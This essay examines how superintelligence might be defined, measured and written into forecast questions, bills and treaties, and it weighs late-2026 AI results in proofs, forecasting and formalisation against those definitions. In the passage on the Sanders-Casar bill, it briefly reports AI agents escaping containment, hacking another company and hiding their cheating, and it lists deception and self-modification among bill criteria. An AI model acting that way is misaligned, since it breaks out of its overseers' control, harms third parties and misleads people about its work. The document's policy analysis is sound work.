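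The general factor probably means something different in AI than in people. A factor describes differences within a group, and the group of AI models runs from small systems of early 2023 to the largest of 2026. Newer models have had more computing power and data, which help with almost everything. If we gave children aged 4 to 16 a vocabulary test, an arithmetic test and a running race, the results would correlate strongly, mainly because older children are better at all three. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many AI capabilities correlate highly with the computing power used in training. Computing power may therefore affect AI models' scores much as age affects the children's. A better comparison with human adults would use models of similar size and date. Among those models, the general factor would probably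 be weaker and specialities like Claudiness more prominent.

Correlations found in people also do not carry over to machines. An adult who can solve university-level calculus problems can almost certainly remember a conversation from yesterday, so an examiner does not need to check. GPT-5, however, scored full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage. A general factor is useful in practice mainly because it lets a tester infer untested abilities from tested ones, and that inference is unsafe when the subject is a new kind of mind.

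Even a perfect correlation between abilities across AI models would not make the models' profiles less jagged. Suppose three successive models are 4, 8 and 16 times as good as people at mathematics, and 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 as good at planning. The two abilities rise in exact proportion, so one number describes each model completely, yet all three models are far better than people at mathematics and worse at planning. The general factor is enough to rank the models, but whether the best one is superhuman overall still depends on the aggregation rule.

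Fourati instead concludes from the human evidence that a measure of AGI should penalise imbalance between abilities. In people, abilities depend on one another. Poor working memory limits reasoning, for example, and extreme imbalance usually goes with impairment. This is a good reason to look for weak points in a machine, but they may differ from those in people. A program that writes its intermediate results to a file can reason well with very little working memory.

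Researchers also don't agree on how many scales would be enough. Epoch AI uses one for its general index, Burnham's analysis suggests two, and Hendrycks and colleagues use ten. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reduces those ten to two dimensions, but vision and hearing don't fit into either.

### Comparing profiles without a single scale

Some critics conclude that intelligence is not a quantity. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that it has many dimensions, so calling a machine smarter than humans makes no sense. Squirrels, for example, can remember where they buried thousands of nuts, which almost no one could do, and nobody has a formula for weighing that memory against the ability to do calculus.

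However, we can compare two profiles without a formula if one *dominates* the other, meaning it is at least as high in every domain and higher in at least one. No scoring rule will put the dominated profile ahead, whatever its weights, as long as a better result never lowers the total. The tester only needs to know who is better within each domain, so Elo points and exam marks don't need a common unit. Kelly's objection therefore works against a claim that a jagged system is smarter than people overall, but not against a claim that a system beats them at everything.

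Dominance across all domains is a very strict test. People do not dominate squirrels, because squirrels are better at remembering where they buried nuts, yet few would deny that people are more intelligent. A definition can avoid this problem by ignoring domains that nobody cares about, as Bostrom does with the phrase "of interest", or by requiring "virtually all" domains instead of all of them. Both solutions bring back the disputes about which domains matter and how to count them.

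Testers can narrow those disputes by publishing the range of weights for which a verdict holds. In the four-domain example, the system comes out ahead on the geometric mean as long as planning and negotiating together get less than two-thirds of the weight, regardless of how programming and writing split the rest. On the harmonic mean, the limit is about 43%. Two people who disagree about whether negotiating deserves 10% or 20% of the weight may then find that both choices give the same verdict.

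## Writing the threshold into a forecast question or a law

A forecast question or a law needs a threshold that someone else can apply years later without asking whoever wrote it, because a forecasting site has to score everyone against a single date and a criminal court has to convict or acquit. A researcher, by contrast, can publish the range of weights for which a conclusion holds.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that a good definition for one purpose may be a bad one for another. A forecaster needs a definition that follows measurable trends. A safety regulator needs an early trigger and can tolerate some false alarms. False alarms are much worse when the definition is used to determine whether a company has broken the law or a contract has ended.

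### Forecast questions

On the website Metaculus, members of the public forecast how many months will pass between the first AGI and the first superintelligence. The question defines superintelligence as an AI that can do any task people could do in 2021 "as well or superior to the best humans in their domain". The date fixes the human benchmark, so later human improvement doesn't raise the threshold. The AI only has to match the best humans, so it can still qualify on tasks where they can't be outdone, such as an exam on which they get a perfect score or a game of tic-tac-toe that they can always draw.

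The domains are much wider than in most definitions because the tasks include physical ones. The examples include professional sport, serving food and Nobel-level discoveries. The AI may design specialised robots instead of doing everything itself, but a system that could reason better than every living scientist would still fail until its robots could play football with professionals. A system might therefore meet Genewein and colleagues' definition first, even though that definition is far more demanding about science.

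The best-known Metaculus question about AGI requires a single system to pass four tests. It must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with hostile judges, assemble a detailed model Ferrari from instructions, and reach set scores on a broad exam and on programming problems. Adding the forecast time from AGI to superintelligence to this question's answer therefore gives a date for superintelligence that depends partly on when a robot can assemble the model car.

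Concrete tests like these make a question easier to resolve, but somebody has to carry them out. A laboratory whose system could build the car may see no reason to spend a week proving it, so the question would stay open after the event it was meant to date. Tests also become outdated, as happened with the exam. Leading models passed the required average by late 2024, when few people thought those models were close to AGI.

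*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, sets unusually specific conditions for its milestones. For an AI system to count as a *superhuman coder*, an AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, and each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 500 research engineers would run 15,000 copies, which would do the work of 450,000 people as good as its best engineer. A *superhuman AI researcher* must meet the same conditions for the whole job of AI research. In the scenario, the coder arrives in March 2027, the researcher in August and superintelligence around the end of the year.

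The coder milestone specifies copies, speed and cost, which most definitions don't. But it ties the threshold to one company's size. A company might meet it by doubling its data centres, without improving its model. If the company doubled its engineering staff, it would need twice as many copies.

For superintelligence itself, *AI 2027* went back to an adverb and required the system to be "much" better than the best human at every cognitive task. The same group's AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced this with a number. An ASI's lead over the best human has to be twice as large as the best human's lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If *B* is the best human's score and *M* is the median professional's, the ASI needs a score of at least

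B + 2(B − M)

In chess, *B* is Magnus Carlsen's record rating of 2882. If the median professional is rated 2500, the ASI needs 3646, and Stockfish just passes at around 3650. If the median is 2450, the ASI needs 3746, and Stockfish fails. So even a well-known case of superhuman performance is borderline, and the result depends on who counts as a professional. On an exam where the best human scores 97% and the median professional 80%, the ASI would need an impossible 131%. The threshold could be met only if the exceptions allowed by "virtually all" included every task of that kind.

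Still, this is a better margin than "greatly" or "far", because two people can calculate it and find out where they disagree. It also adapts to the field, since a small lead is enough where the best people are barely ahead of their colleagues.

The new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the group's earlier model did. The milestone had also changed, to an "automated coder" that can replace a project's entire coding staff, but the group attributed most of the delay to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before that point. The scenario's date of 2027 was its authors' most likely year. Their median dates were generally later because their forecasts had a long tail of later years.

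### One event, two wordings, 69 years

In 2023 AI Impacts used two definitions to ask thousands of AI researchers when machines would overtake people at work. "High-level machine intelligence" would exist when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" would arrive when machines could do the same for every occupation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reports that the median date for a 50% chance was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor.

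An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but its median forecast date was 69 years later. Slow adoption cannot explain the gap, because both questions asked what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

The wording probably led people to imagine different things. Respondents may have thought of a list of benchmarks when they read "every task", and of surgeons, nannies and priests when they read "every occupation". They also answered questions about several particular jobs before the one about full automation, which may have reminded them how much each job involves. Whatever the cause, the gap is a reason for caution about any single date for superintelligence, a vaguer term than either of these. A survey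 with only one question can't show how much a different wording would have changed the answer.

More recent work by the Forecasting Research Institute uses scenarios instead of a threshold. Its panel of experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and estimated how likely each was to best match the world in 2030. In results published in November 2025, they gave an average of 23% to the rapid scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. A description is harder to misread than "every task", because respondents can picture it. But each description combines several events, and if only some of them happen, judges will have to decide which description is closest.

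### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Forecasters who write a bad question lose some information. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a definition that could send people to prison for up to 20 years. A summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two ways for a system to qualify as artificial superintelligence:

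- An *ability test* covers any system whose cognitive abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level.
- A *disempowerment test* covers AI systems capable enough to plan humanity's disempowerment and carry it out, for example by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

The ability test in this summary covers AGI. Most authors use that term for a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks, and Morris and colleagues would put such a system three levels below superintelligence. If "human" means the median adult, the test may also cover AI systems that were on sale before the bill was drafted. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues had already given GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, relative to a well-educated adult. A prosecutor could argue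 that such abilities amount to a broad range, and the wording doesn't settle whether they do.

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September appears to be narrower. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, links to the bill text and reports that a system must beat human cognitive performance in "most domains or tasks". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also report that a system must exceed human cognition, and neither mentions matching it.

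Requiring a system to exceed people removes one problem, but a tiny lead would be enough, and "human" still doesn't specify which people to compare it with. If it means the median adult, a modest AGI would qualify. If it means the best specialist in each field, the test is close to Morris and colleagues' Level 5. "Domains or tasks" is also ambiguous, because a system could beat people in 40% of domains but at 70% of tasks if most of the listed tasks came from the domains it was good at.

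This much vagueness is a legal risk as well as a scientific one. US courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. A developer also may not learn what a model can do until after training it, when the forbidden development has already happened.

The disempowerment test is a strategic definition, so it can cover a system like the invented hacker, which is worse than most adults at nearly everything. Its plural "systems" could also cover a collection of Drexler's services. But the same model might pass in March and fail in June if banks and power companies fixed their software in between. The words about the US government could also make the test too broad, because a good propaganda tool might "undermine" a government without endangering humanity.

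Neither test measures whether humans can control a machine, which seems to be what worries the sponsors most. The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the target as "machines humans cannot control". Under the ability test, a brilliant machine would be illegal even if it always obeyed. The test would allow a mediocre machine that ignored shutdown commands, although the new federal agency in the bill would supervise removing that capability.

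Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The argument is most convincing for a separate list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call, include deceiving humans, modifying one's own functions and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors' announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment, hacked the company Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating, so by that account existing agents had already deceived people.

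How much this matters depends on whether the list defines what is banned or gives warning signs. Roll Call reports that Casar described a ban on systems with these characteristics. Stan reports that the bill's official summary treats one of them, self-modification, as a warning sign. A warning sign can reasonably cover systems already on the market, because investigating one takes little effort, but a prison penalty that broad would be harder to justify.

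An earlier bill, Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, makes better use of a low threshold. It would set up a federal programme to assess advanced systems. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the programme would look for systems that match or exceed human cognition across most domains, operate autonomously for long periods and could modify themselves to escape human control. The ability condition is as loose as the one in the Sanders-Casar summary, but the other conditions narrow it, and meeting them leads to an assessment. Another summary of the bill, from CongressDocket, replaces "match or exceed" with "superhuman cognitive performance", which makes the threshold sound much higher.

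### Calling for a ban and enforcing one

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The statement describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Unlike the Sanders-Casar definition, this clearly leaves out a system that only matches people. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

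Nobody could convict a company under this wording, because "significantly", "essentially" and "broad" have no numbers attached. But the statement was a petition, so it needed words that many people could sign. The vagueness becomes a problem when lawmakers repeat the demand without adding the missing detail. A draft bill on data centres that the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) released in March quotes the call for a prohibition among its findings, but omits the description of what the signatories wanted to prohibit.

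In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty with a more serious approach to enforcement. It defines an ASI by a takeover test much like the one in the later bill, as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would check how much computing power goes into training instead of having to apply that test. They can count chips and monitor data centres before a model is trained, when nobody can yet measure its abilities.

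The draft would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require governments to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 does very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. At that rate, 1,000 chips would reach the limit in about 29 days, while 16 chips, the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored, would take nearly five years. An unmonitored cluster is therefore too slow to be much of a threat, at least with current methods.

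The treaty would treat unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build ASI, whatever the developer intended. Most cases would therefore not require an argument about what "superintelligence" means, but the treaty would also forbid many harmless models. Its limit is 10²⁴ operations, compared with the 10²⁵ at which the Sanders-Casar bill would pause development and the 10²⁶ at which, according to CongressDocket, Hawley's bill starts to count a system as advanced.

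Computing power is also a poor guide to ability over time. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take only about 10²⁴ in two years. A fixed limit would then let through the models it was meant to stop. The treaty also restricts research into better algorithms to prevent this, but that restriction is much harder to verify than a count of chips.

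| Document | What a system has to be able to do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley's bill, September 2025 | Match or exceed humans in most domains, work autonomously for long periods and potentially modify itself to escape control | Federal assessment |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | A call for prohibition |
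| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Prohibition, enforced mainly through limits on computing power |
| Sanders and Casar's summary, 3 September 2026 | Match or exceed humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or disempower humanity | A ban, with up to 20 years in prison |
| The introduced bill, as Stan reports it | Beat humans in most domains or tasks, or destroy or disempower humanity | A ban, with up to 20 years in prison |

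The harshest consequence in the table, prison, is tied to one of the loosest ability tests. If anything, prison should require a strict test, and a loose one should be used for assessments.

### When a government uses the word for all AI

A drafter also has to account for readers who use "superintelligence" to mean something else. On 29 September 2026, the White House's Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage but kept the existing statutory meaning. The main federal definition, from a 2020 law, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, which includes spam filters.

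President Trump had said the week before that the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake", Roll Call reported. The order also asked for a new definition within 60 days, by 28 November. While the old meaning applies, the term "super intelligence" in federal purchasing may cover software as basic as a spam filter.

An executive order cannot amend a statute, so a law that defines "superintelligence" for itself would avoid the confusion. Documents that use the word without defining it are at risk. If an insurance policy excludes damage caused by "superintelligence", the insurer could cite the federal usage and refuse to pay for damage caused by a faulty chatbot. The customer could respond that the chatbot does not meet Bostrom's definition.

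### What the published criteria reward

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes five criteria for judging whether a definition of AGI can settle a public dispute, and they apply equally well to superintelligence.

- Competent testers should agree on whether a system has passed.
- The definition should require breadth, either through a list of domains fixed in advance or through tasks the system was not prepared for.
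- It should state whether a system has to set its own goals, or whether doing well when prompted is enough.
- It should say precisely whom or what the system has to match.
- The rule should keep its meaning over time, and changes should not apply to results that are already known.

A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change the rule. The paper gives no total score because a total would hide the disagreements it is meant to expose.

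The ability test in Sanders and Casar's summary would do badly on most of these criteria, because it lists no domains, doesn't address autonomy and has no comparator more precise than "human". The Metaculus definition would do better, since it uses the best humans as its comparator and specifies a year. The audit is especially useful for contracts. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. The agreement settles who verifies the claim, but a panel without a precise definition would have to write its own after the claim was made.

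None of the criteria covers how large a lead a definition should require. This hardly matters for AGI, which only has to match people, but a definition of superintelligence could meet every criterion while requiring a lead of only a hundredth of a percentage point. The criteria include time and cost only as part of the comparator's description. The breadth criterion would also count against a disempowerment test, although a narrow system may be the one a regulator most needs to catch. The paper accepts that people with other purposes would weight the criteria differently.

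A bigger omission is the consequences of being wrong. Two definitions can be equally precise even if only one would stop a dangerous system in time. A limit on computing power is easy to test and keeps its meaning for decades, even if the models it permits become more dangerous every year.

### A checklist and a rewritten clause

Anyone drafting a threshold could work through these steps.

1. Decide what the threshold triggers and which mistake would be worse, a false alarm or a miss.
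2. Name the human side: how many people, with what training, and with the tools of which year.
3. List the domains before testing any system, and give the number in which it has to win.
4. Set the margin in a unit that testers can measure, and decide who gets the benefit of statistical doubt.
5. Fix the time and money for each side, and whether copies or several models working together count as one system.
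6. State whether prompted performance is enough, and how much modification a tester may make first.
7. Name who chooses the tasks, who runs the test, who pays for it and who hears appeals.
8. Limit changes to future systems. In a forecast question, also state what happens if nobody runs the test.
9. Try the wording on a pocket calculator, Stockfish, a large company and a system like the invented hacker. If any of the answers seems absurd, start again.

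Here is how the ability test might look after this treatment. The numbers are illustrative.

> "Artificial superintelligence" means an AI system, including any copies or models that one operator runs together, that outperforms the comparison team in at least 18 of the 20 domains in Schedule 1. The system may take the test as supplied or after changes costing less than 1% of the cost of its original training. It outperforms the team in a domain if it produces the better result on at least 52 of 60 tasks that neither side has seen. The team consists of five specialists in the domain, who have five working days per task and the tools in Schedule 2. The system has half a working day per task and may cost no more to run than the team. Results obtained by prompting the system count. An independent institute shall choose the tasks, judge the results without knowing which side produced them, and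 hear appeals through a separate panel. Changes to either Schedule apply only to systems whose training begins after the change.

The test creates the margin by giving the system only a tenth of the team's time, a handicap like making a chess program start without a knight. Even a narrow win on quality therefore means a large lead. Testing the human teams would take 1,200 tasks and 6,000 person-weeks, or about 125 person-years. At $200,000 per person-year, that would cost about $25 million, which a government could afford. It could also reuse the human results for as long as the tasks stayed secret.

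Of the three invented systems, the slow one fails on time and cost. The hacker fails on breadth, so a law would still need a separate clause for single dangerous abilities. The short-term system passes because it can keep track of a goal for about a week, and no task in the test lasts longer than that. A legislature concerned mainly with long-term plots would need longer tasks, which would make its test more expensive.

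Requiring a score of 52 out of 60 guards against luck, since a system that really wins 75% of the time would reach it in a given domain only about 2% of the time. But requiring that score in all 18 domains makes the test much stricter. If luck in one domain did not affect another, a system with a true win rate of 85% in every domain would pass about 3 times in 100,000, and one with a rate of 92% would pass about 93% of the time. A law intended to ban systems that win more than 75% of the time would in practice ban those that win more than roughly 90%.

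For a criminal ban that may be right, because the accused should get the benefit of the doubt. For permission to release a model, the burden of proof could instead fall on the developer, who might have to show that the system wins no more than 37 of 60 tasks in at least three domains and so cannot reach the required 18 domains. A system that truly won 75% of the time would score that low in a given domain only about 1.5% of the time. Systems that failed both tests would be legal to build but not to release, and the state would not have to claim to know which side of the threshold they were on.

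## Testing the AI systems of December 2026 against the definitions

Nobody has run a test like the one in that clause, so any verdict on today's AI has to rest on results produced for other purposes. These results come from different systems. For example, unreleased models found several of the mathematical proofs, and startups built some of the best forecasting programs.

The definitions apply to one system at a time, but the simplest test is a generous one that pools the best AI result in each domain, regardless of which system achieved it. If those results fall short of a definition, none of the systems meets it. Pooled results that satisfy a definition would be weaker evidence, because they might come from several systems. How much of the work people did also matters.

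### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Every mathematician who has tried an open problem has failed to solve it, so solving one means outperforming all of them at that task.

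*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes compiling the proof's 17 million lines of Lean, in 175,187 files, and running them through Lean's own checker and a second, independently written one. Neither checker found an error.

Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since his student days, and he chose the strategy of carrying over two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting. He says Claude then far outpaced him, partly in areas of mathematics that he doesn't know well. The proof is therefore evidence of what Claude can do with a first-rate mathematician guiding it, but it doesn't show whether Claude could have found the approach alone.

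A person may also have matched the result. Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Those mathematicians are still working through it. If it is correct, an unaided human was able to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

Claude's first version was also very long. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers, but his draft of 22 November still relied on the Lean files for the central inequality. The first version would score poorly under a definition that counts explaining mathematics as well as proving it.

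People did less of the mathematics in the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how often a computer has to read its input. Some quantum algorithms need exponentially fewer reads than ordinary ones when the input has a hidden pattern. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis showed that this cannot happen for yes-or-no questions on most inputs, provided a certain statement about polynomials is true.

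After *T* reads, a quantum computer's chance of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits of the input, of degree at most 2*T*. The conjecture was that any such polynomial, unless it is nearly constant, has at least one bit that noticeably changes its value when flipped. If so, an ordinary computer can read that bit, find the most influential bit in what remains, and repeat until the answer hardly depends on the rest. The number of reads it needs grows only as a fixed power of *T*.

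*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), reports that PSI ran an unreleased Anthropic model inside its own research system, and that the system had a complete proof on the third day of a run. People had built the system and published several of the ideas the proof combines. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that he doesn't know how much PSI's system added to the model.

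Aaronson also thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture themselves given some more years. Four researchers at Stanford had settled a special case in August. So the AI was much faster than the people working on the problem, but its proof is weak evidence that it can find proofs they never would.

Published successes make AI look better than it is, because companies have little reason to announce the problems it failed to solve. Aaronson assumed that OpenAI had tried his conjecture, and was surprised that it was missing from the results the company released in October. But by Williams's count, that release contained 706 significant results, more than any mathematician has ever produced at once. In mathematics alone, AI probably outperforms every individual, at least when a skilled person chooses the problem.

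Another of OpenAI's results can be compared with the work of a small research field. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with *n* rows by the school method takes about *n*³ steps. Volker Strassen showed in the late 1960s that about *n*^2.81 steps are enough, and specialists have looked for the lowest possible exponent ever since. Between 2010 and 2024 they lowered the best proven upper limit on it from about 2.376 to 2.371.

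OpenAI's AI lowered it to 2.25 in October 2026, and in November proved that no method can do better. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the answer was 2. He had not expected a proof of any limit above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science.

This is the kind of evidence that Genewein and colleagues' definition calls for, because the AI could not have learned the answer from the field's papers. But probably no more than a few dozen people worked seriously on the exponent at any one time. A group of 30,000 might have done much better in ten years, and the definition requires the AI to beat such groups in virtually every domain.

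### Forecasting

Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions. In summer 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). This was a statistical tie, because if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 94% of the time.

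The professionals led the bots by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026 their lead had fallen to 1.25. The change from spring to summer was too small to distinguish from luck, so it doesn't show that the bots are about to move ahead.

The best individual forecasters still have an edge over bots. On a leaderboard that ranks each person and bot individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the previous round. So a limit on how well anyone could forecast these questions does not explain the tie between teams.

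Adding bots made the bot team perform worse, and all 274 together trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. A definition that lets the AI run many copies of itself should therefore also let it choose which copies' outputs to use.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, explains that a typical AI forecaster is a frontier model inside a program that guides it through a long research process, with prompts, tools and advice on when to start further agents. The Metaculus result therefore compares professional forecasters with AI models combined with the work of the developers who built these programs.

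Results elsewhere look somewhat better for AI. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents have probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute. AI agents also held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup in August, and AFP reported that they finished first and second. De Neufville works with one of the companies that make such agents, but a year earlier he wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

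Beating a prediction market would be stronger evidence, because a market combines the judgement of everyone who trades in it. The founder of one startup told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and Alexander believes him. But founders whose AI lost money are less likely to talk about it at conferences, and a trader who starts with $35 can profit from small mispriced bets that would be useless to a large fund. Several years of profits on large sums would be more convincing.

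Even if all these claims are true, they put AI slightly or moderately ahead of the best forecasters, which is not enough to meet definitions that require a system to greatly exceed them.

### Two huge formalisations

Mathematicians formalise a proof by rewriting it in a language such as Lean. Human teams have spent years on large formalisation projects, which makes them a useful comparison for AI.

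Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to formalise a proof, with £1 million and five years for the work. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude formalised a proof in 11 days, working largely autonomously.

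Five years is about 166 times as long as 11 days, but the two projects had different aims. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard writes that he had promised to reduce the theorem only to results known in the 1980s, whereas Claude proved all of it. But he had also promised to add modern number theory to Lean's shared library and to write a guide to help people explore the modern proof, and Claude did neither. Claude's 13.4 million lines take nearly 20 times as long to compile as the whole library. Buzzard also wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million.

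Staff at Anthropic occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics. Their main contribution came earlier, in the software that organised the work. Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University, breaks a theorem into small tasks and tracks the dependencies between them. Columbia DAPLab reports that early attempts without it failed because agents lost track of these dependencies and duplicated work.

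In Imas and colleagues' terms, much of the coordination came from a platform that people designed. It seems fair to let the AI use it, since human teams also have project software. But the success doesn't show that the agents could have organised such a large project by themselves.

The second, larger project dealt with the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is roughly 15,000 pages long. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that formalised it in 24 days.

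*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors, who gave the agents an initial plan of the proof. If all 31 had worked every day of the run, they would have put in about two person-years, not counting any preparation.

We can estimate how much work people would have needed to do without AI from one part of the classification, the Feit-Thompson theorem. Fifteen people took six years to formalise it, according to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper. That is at most 90 person-years for a theorem whose original proof had 255 pages. At the same rate, 15,000 pages would take about 5,300 person-years. This estimate is probably too high, since later teams could have reused the groundwork and the fifteen may not all have worked full time.

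No real team could have competed with the agents on this task, but a group of 30,000 experts could have come much closer. If they divided the 5,300 person-years of work perfectly, they would finish in about nine weeks, less than three times as long as the agents took. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an ASI should be ten times as fast. In practice, people could not divide the work so neatly, so the agents' lead might well be larger.

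Both projects are better evidence of how much difficult work AI can do, and how fast, than of how original it is. Buzzard writes that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the mathematics from the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Axiom's agents had to be a little more inventive, because one published argument turned out to have a problem and they had to work around it.

### Doing the work of an organisation

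Unlike a formalisation, most of a company's work has no fixed goal and no computer that accepts or rejects every step. The evidence of AI capability in such work is much weaker.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. An AI that could take over the laboratory's work should be able to make nearly all of these changes alone. DeepMind also found no significant speed-up in its AI progress.

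The 88% doesn't measure how much people added to each change. An engineer might have rewritten half the code or typed one sentence of instructions, and a company may keep people involved so that somebody is accountable. But together with the lack of a speed-up, the figure is good evidence that Google DeepMind's AI had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research, which requires the AI to replace any team working on AI.

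AI systems also fall short in tests of ordinary professional work. Hong found that even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest models on the market, did not meet the standard for an employee at Epoch AI. Its staff work mainly with text, data and code, which should suit a language model better than running a hospital or a building firm. If AI cannot reliably replace one of these employees, it is a long way from replacing a large corporation.

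These results can be reconciled with the mathematics. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best human experts, but the problems had clear scores. METR found in November that models did worse on work that needs judgement than on work a computer can check, and an employee has to do both.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described the findings in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026. Finding such weaknesses is the clearest recent case of a strategically relevant capability, because anyone who can break the encryption of banks or armies can steal from them or spy on them.

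The companies have not named the algorithms or disclosed their methods, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the work humans did. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use. According to Bloomingbit, the *Financial Times* reported that the discovery does not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

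Finding a mathematical weakness is also only one step towards breaking into a computer system. An attacker may need years of computing to exploit it, or access to messages that are hard to intercept. Bostrom's hacking superpower requires an AI to be able to take over computers and infrastructure, and the announcement doesn't show that any model can.

A decisive strategic advantage is further away still. Two rival companies made discoveries of this kind at about the same time, told the US government before they told the public, and rescheduled their own move to the newer standards for the first half of 2027, earlier than planned. A single owner who had kept the discovery secret would have gained far more from it. The same models might therefore be much more dangerous if there were only one leading laboratory.

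### The verdicts

In the table, "undecidable" means that the definition leaves out something a tester would need, or that the people who could supply the evidence are withholding it.

| Definition | Verdict | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | Not met | The best forecasters are at least level with AI, so it is not "much smarter" in practically every field |
| Bostrom, 2014, if "humans" means the best minds | Not met | The same tie in forecasting, and failure at ordinary research work |
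| Bostrom, 2014, if "humans" means average adults | Undecidable | It has no list of domains, and no number for "greatly" |
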